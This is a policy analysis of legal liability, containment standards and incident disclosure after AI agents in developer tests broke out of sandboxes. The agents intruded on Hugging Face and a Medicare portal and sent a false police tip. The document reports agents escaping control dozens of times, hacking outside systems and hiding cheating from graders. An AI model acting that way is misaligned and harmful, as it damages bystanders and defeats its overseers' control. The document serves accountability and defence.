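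No form of liability works well for a loss larger than the company can pay. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a chance of catastrophe, so that developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The July intrusion did modest damage, so ordinary compensation would give OpenAI only a weak incentive to prevent something far worse.

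### Why hacking laws fit poorly

If a person had done what the agents did at Hugging Face, prosecutors would probably have had a straightforward case. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. But no one at OpenAI appears to have intended the agents to do this.

Cohen and colleagues think one clause could still apply, covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could be reckless. The clause's wording makes this argument difficult, because the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

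Schneier asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, a program that spread across university and government computers after Robert Morris, a student, released it in 1988. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris did mean his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, however inadequately, to keep its models away from them.

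A prosecutor might get around this by proving wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of facts that would reveal a crime. Alston & Bird wrote that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions could change the analysis of an otherwise unexpected attack. OpenAI's June alert is relevant, but making a bad decision about an alert isn't the same as choosing not to learn the truth. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise AI-related cases under the CFAA, but prosecutors must still prove intent.

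Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA, which covers many of the purely financial losses that negligence usually excludes, including the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. However, a CFAA claim requires intent, which negligence does not, and the statute rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software.

Courts may be more willing to blame a company after someone has told it to stop. In *Amazon v Perplexity*, Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI browser kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon withdrew permission. Alston & Bird reported that a judge granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Perplexity had built its product to enter those accounts, so the case is a limited guide to accidental break-ins. It would be more relevant if a developer kept running a model after a website owner complained.

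The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Its basic offence requires a person to intend unauthorised access, so Mishcon de Reya questioned whether it would cover a careless release. Another offence in the Act covers recklessness about damage, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. Parliament could create an offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous system. The LessWrong post suggests a more radical approach: examining whether the AI had intent and treating the company as if it had done the hacking itself. Courts would then have to decide what it means for a model to intend something before they had settled much simpler questions about its developer.

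### When an evaluator opens the boundary

The Irregular breaches also raise the question of which company is responsible, because the one that left the connection open had not developed the models. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects responsibility to remain with organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system. In an outside test, different organisations may fill those roles. No court appears to have divided liability between a developer and an evaluator, so the likely answer has to come from general rules.

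The evaluator would be the most obvious defendant, since it controlled the network and made the error. A company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence. But the developer can be liable for its own carelessness, for instance by supplying a dangerous model without checking the evaluator's containment. Anthropic has acknowledged that either company could have found the open connection. US courts also make exceptions when the hired work is inherently dangerous, and in *Rylands* the man who hired the contractors was liable even though they had made the mistake.

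If the developer and the evaluator are both at fault, many US courts let the victim recover the full financial loss from either one. Suppose a bystander loses $1 million and a court finds the evaluator 70% responsible. The bystander could collect everything from the developer, which could then seek $700,000 from the evaluator. If the evaluator had run out of money, the developer would bear the full $1 million. This rule suits bystanders, who had no say in whether the developer chose a small or large contractor.

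The developer and evaluator can agree in advance to split the cost differently. Zick advises organisations to write contracts that cover adversarial testing, containment, emergency shutdown, cooperation after an incident and who compensates whom. Such a contract can't take away the bystander's claim, because the bystander didn't sign it.

Porcaro suggests holding the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and strictly liable. A large cloud company could afford to pay, but it is less able to prevent the harm than either the developer or the evaluator.

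### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* described it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also alleges a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

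The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to state investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

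In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This resembles Hand's comparison, but it applies to OpenAI's testing as a whole and doesn't depend on what one victim lost.

The state is asking for a $2,500 penalty from each defendant per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably protect bystanders more than the penalties would.

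Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a court to stop the developers from building or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups say the dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work. That injury is much less direct than a break-in, and halting all new models goes far beyond what is necessary to protect bystanders from test runs.

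No organisation that a model broke into appears to have announced a claim or settlement of its own by mid-November. Some may have settled privately, and others may have decided their losses weren't worth a lawsuit. The courts have not yet tested how far negligence law protects bystanders.

### Matching containment to the hazard, as biologists do

Lawsuits mostly come after someone has suffered harm, while biologists decide how to contain a microbe before they work with it. METR argued in 2025 that society should require strong security from developers of powerful AI, as it does from researchers who study dangerous pathogens.

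US laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, and ordinary good practice is enough. Level 2 adds restricted access and protective equipment for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3, for diseases such as tuberculosis, adds ventilation that draws air inwards so that germs don't drift out. At level 4, staff handle agents such as Ebola inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply.

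The containment level depends on both the microbe and the procedure. A procedure that sprays the microbe into the air may need stricter containment than one that keeps it in a dish. An AI version would likewise have to consider both the model and the task. The same model might need little protection while it summarises stored documents, but an air gap while it attacks a practice network with its refusals turned off. OpenAI's August rules already do some of this, since they were stricter for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

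To set the levels, developers would need to measure how well a model can break into defended systems and how often it tries to leave its limits when a task goes wrong. A weak model may try to leave more often than a skilled one. Developers would also have to estimate how much harm an escape could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and how easily one escaped agent could help others escape.

Microbiologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before it arrives. But a model in training can gain skills from one week to the next, so its developer might learn that it needed level 4 containment only after it had escaped from level 2. To avoid this, the developer would have to start at a strict level, relax it only after testing, and test again as training continued.

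Even the strictest biological facilities can fail at a shared weak point. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-containment site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains that served both a public institute and a private vaccine company. The organisations involved had discussed replacing the pipes for years, but nobody had paid for the work.

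Inspectors can measure a laboratory's airflow and test its filters, so "biosafety level 3" means much the same thing in different buildings. AI developers have no equivalent for sandboxes. They could start by reporting how long each type of sandbox contains a particular model that knows its layout, and how quickly staff can stop a run once the model starts trying to escape.

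## What is owed after a model reaches someone else's system

Even careful containment will sometimes fail, and the people affected then depend on how the developer responds. In ordinary computer security, the well-established practice is to stop the activity, keep the evidence, tell the owner, help with the repair and publish when it is safe. Paying victims is much less customary. In 2026, developers usually stopped a run soon after they understood what it had done, but they often took weeks or months to find out, and OpenAI waited several more weeks before telling one government.

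### Stopping the run and keeping the evidence

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems under written rules that list the permitted targets. The rules normally require a tester who strays onto someone else's system to stop at once and report it. A developer whose model reaches someone else's system should likewise stop the run at once and report it. The developer should also stop other runs that use the same model and set-up, because they may repeat the mistake.

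Anthropic now has a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would help only with failures the classifier detects, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July through a connection the model was allowed to use. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and only then stopped the automated test that had produced it.

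Stopping a run carelessly can destroy evidence. Security teams often disconnect a compromised machine from the network before they switch it off, because switching it off erases its memory. They copy the disk and logs, and record who handles each copy. An AI developer also needs to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the full transcript. Anthropic still had these for the attacks it disclosed in July, so it could rerun them with altered evidence. The affected organisation mostly needs times, network addresses and account names, so it can find the model's activity in its own logs.

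On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover near misses as well as cases in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's rules or controls. Under the practices, developers should prepare ways to cut an agent off quickly, run drills, and resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment.

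The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads. This exclusion may help researchers study why models misbehave, but it should make no difference to a bystander, who needs the run stopped and an explanation in either case.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The worst documented delay in telling a bystander involved Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards usually applied to public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

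Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The break-in happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The delay was 83 days in either country's time. Tom's Hardware reported 84 days, counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

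OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". It said it had found no evidence that the model had read patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing. Staff at Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

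An incident notice reports a break-in that has already happened, so it is more urgent than a vulnerability report, which describes a way someone could break in. Security researchers regularly send vulnerability reports to public inboxes, where they can often wait until the next working day. OpenAI's message described an intrusion, but its label and destination made it look routine. Good practice would have been to phone the agency's security chief, contact the national cyber authority at the same time and ask for an acknowledgement.

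OpenAI also had a chance to raise the matter in person. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in by then.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded that the response "was not good enough". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This makes the delay more serious, because the agency could not protect itself until OpenAI told it about the breach.

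### Slow to find, slow to tell

A developer can be slow to notice what its model did, slow to tell the victim, or both. The table lists the two delays separately for the main cases with published dates. The State Department entry concerns 20 incomplete visa applications that a Claude model submitted through a public form, one in May and the rest in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

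| Affected organisation | Model's action | Developer found out | Developer told the organisation | Time to find out | Time to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| US State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | More than 3 months for the first form | About 2 weeks or less |
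| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | About 9 days | About 1 day |
| Three companies breached in Irregular's environment | April or later | From 23 July | Two of them by 30 July | Up to about 3 months | Up to 7 days for those two |

Most of the delay came from slow detection. Even at Services Australia, where OpenAI waited longest to report the break-in, it had taken longer to notice it. A rule requiring prompt reporting would therefore leave much of the delay in place unless developers also monitored their runs more closely.

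Detection was slow partly because there was so much data to search. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reported. But searching old records is expensive partly because nobody caught the incidents when they happened. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

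OpenAI said it delayed a second time in Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. This reason has some merit. A mistaken or vague notice can lead an organisation to run an expensive search for damage that never happened, and OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organisations.

Waiting to tell the owner is worse when the model got in through a flaw, because someone else may use the same one. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reported. On that estimate, 29 days is a very long time to wait. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

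European cyber security law already handles this trade-off by requiring notice in stages. Under the NIS2 directive, important organisations that suffer a significant incident must send their authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. AI developers could likewise send bystanders an early warning that gives the time, the system and a contact, and provide the details later.

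Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity. The Philadelphia police waited nine days, which is at the slow end of that promise, though a false tip in a spam folder was less urgent than an open flaw.

### What the law required

Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, because intruders rarely report what they did. If the agent had taken patients' records, Services Australia would have had to consider telling the patients. No comparable law clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Newer laws put duties on AI developers, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for much larger disasters.

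California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers four situations:

- someone gets at or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
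- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law applies whether or not a model has been released, so it can cover training and testing. But the Medicare break-in and the false tip don't come close to meeting any of its triggers. The Hugging Face intrusion might meet the last trigger, since some agents tried to hide cheating from automated graders, but a regulator would still have to find that these attempts showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

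New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of these cases.

The EU AI Act covers lesser harms than the American laws do. Its Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These include death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines from the day a developer learns its model was involved. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

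The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but a false police tip does not. It is less certain whether the rules apply before a model is released. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, whereas the code expects developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including training. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release is therefore a difficult case. TNW reported that by 25 August no European authority had said publicly that a developer had notified it of any of the incidents. The unit that enforces these rules had about 36 people.

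| Rule | Deadline after discovery | Models in training or testing | Harm to outsiders short of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days under the code | Uncertain before release | Covered if serious |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Covered | Mostly not covered |
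| White House instruction of 9 October 2026 | Immediately | Covered in practice | Covered, with no stated penalty |

The three laws share two gaps. They require developers to report to a government office but give the affected organisation no right to hear from the developer. Their deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that barely monitors its runs may never have to report anything. If the five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 59 days after it happened.

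### Repair, payment and publication

A developer can make repairs much easier because it has a record of everything its model did. It should give the owner a list of the files the model read, created or changed, the accounts it used and anything it left behind. Services Australia had to confirm the flaw with its own specialists, although OpenAI had offered supporting evidence. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the government had told Anthropic to help affected organizations fix their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Some owners will not want the company behind the intrusion inside their network, so the developer could pay for a security firm they choose.

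The developer's transcripts may also contain copies of the victim's private data. Investigators need this evidence, but nobody should train a model on it. A sensible arrangement is to seal one copy, remove the rest, and delete the sealed copy when the victim and any investigators agree.

Ordinary security practice is less helpful on compensation. Penetration testers usually settle liability in their contracts and carry insurance, but a bystander has no contract with an AI developer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced payments to Services Australia or the Philadelphia police. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit", The Pulse of NH reported. A developer can cover an affected organisation's investigation costs without waiting for a claim or a court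 ruling.

These sums would often be small. If each of the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified spent $10,000 (an invented figure) checking its systems, paying all of them would cost $1 million, or about two days' spending on OpenAI's own review.

Security researchers normally give a system's owner time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Developers should do the same, and should ask victims before naming them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic withheld the names of the outside bodies in its October report partly because some had asked it to. The Philadelphia police preferred to announce the false tip themselves before the report came out. In Canberra, by contrast, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

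A victim's wish for privacy is a good reason to withhold its name but not what the model did, since others may be exposed to the same behaviour. The Australian government has also been selective, publishing the recommendations of its review of the breach but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

### What governments have done

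The strongest American response came on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force Trump had announced five days earlier, told AI companies to notify affected parties and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan reported that the task force described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty.

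Unlike the state and European laws, the instruction requires companies to tell the victims. Its legal force is doubtful, though a company that depends on government goodwill may obey it anyway. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law makes AI developers report safety incidents, that bills to require such reports have stalled in Congress, and that the task force isn't a regulator.

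Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing a process for developers to report incidents to the federal government. Clayton, who leads the task force, has said it is considering making reports mandatory. The task force has until the start of February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to send Trump its recommendations. In November it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

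Such leniency has a reasonable precedent in US aviation, where regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This has produced a large body of information about near misses. The protection should cover fines, but victims should keep their right to compensation. A company should also have to tell the victim to qualify, because otherwise it could avoid fines with a report that never reaches the people at risk.

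Two American inquiries cover past conduct. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Neither appears to have published findings. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the task force's leaders. His agency is therefore investigating the companies while he helps run a body whose stated aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI.

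Australia has promised more. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the review, and the government plans a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. Officials will consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Companies that report incidents promptly would probably get some protection from penalties.

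EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, although headlines described them as mandatory reporting. Australia's national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are supposed to settle how developers must notify the government, and legislation may follow in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The Australian Federal Police has not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody formally reported a crime.

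None of these governments appears to have made a binding rule about where developers may carry out risky runs. The American agencies' recommended practices come closest, with strict allowlists and a monitored gateway for network traffic, but they are voluntary. One obligation Australia is considering would require safety controls at every stage of a model's development, which could eventually cover where a run takes place and what it connects to. California proposed safety and security standards for developers on 18 November, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

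### Warning people sooner

A shared contact point would be the easiest improvement. Michael's reporting process could become one for the United States, and Albanese wants Australia's standards to specify a proper channel. A developer that found its model in someone else's system would contact one office, which would know how to reach the right person. The office could also notice when one model has entered several organisations' systems. But relaying messages takes time, as the nine days in Canberra showed, so the developer should warn the affected organisation and the central office at the same time.

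Reporting incidents across borders is harder. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Delo argues that each government must first find a way to get the information from its own companies.

Identifying marks on test traffic could let a bystander report a problem before the developer notices it. Researchers who scan the whole internet have done something similar for years. Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman, who built the scanning tool ZMap, recommended in 2013 that researchers make their machines easy to identify and give the owners of scanned systems a way to opt out. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems carry identifiers that could help people trace incidents.

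A developer could adapt the idea by sending all web traffic from its runs through a published set of addresses and attaching a digital signature that only it can produce. Philadelphia's web team could then have looked up the source of the false tip and called Anthropic in July. The traffic would be unmarked if a model got out by another route, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from someone else's container. Some websites would also treat marked agents differently, which would make the test less realistic, but that is a smaller problem than having an unidentified agent on someone else's website.

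Insurance would address the cost rather than the delay. In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed compulsory insurance for frontier developers, modelled on the rules for American nuclear power. Under those rules, each operator buys private cover, and all operators contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds it. His scheme is for catastrophes, so it would not help a police department that received a false tip or a small company that faced a week of repairs.

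A fund for small losses might suit bystanders better. The United States has one for oil spills, financed largely by a charge on each barrel of oil. It can pay for clean-up and damage when the polluter is unknown or refuses to pay. An AI version could charge developers based on how much computing they use in runs with live internet access. Someone whose system a model had entered could then recover modest costs without suing, even before anyone knew whose model it was. Developers would pay less if they kept their runs offline.
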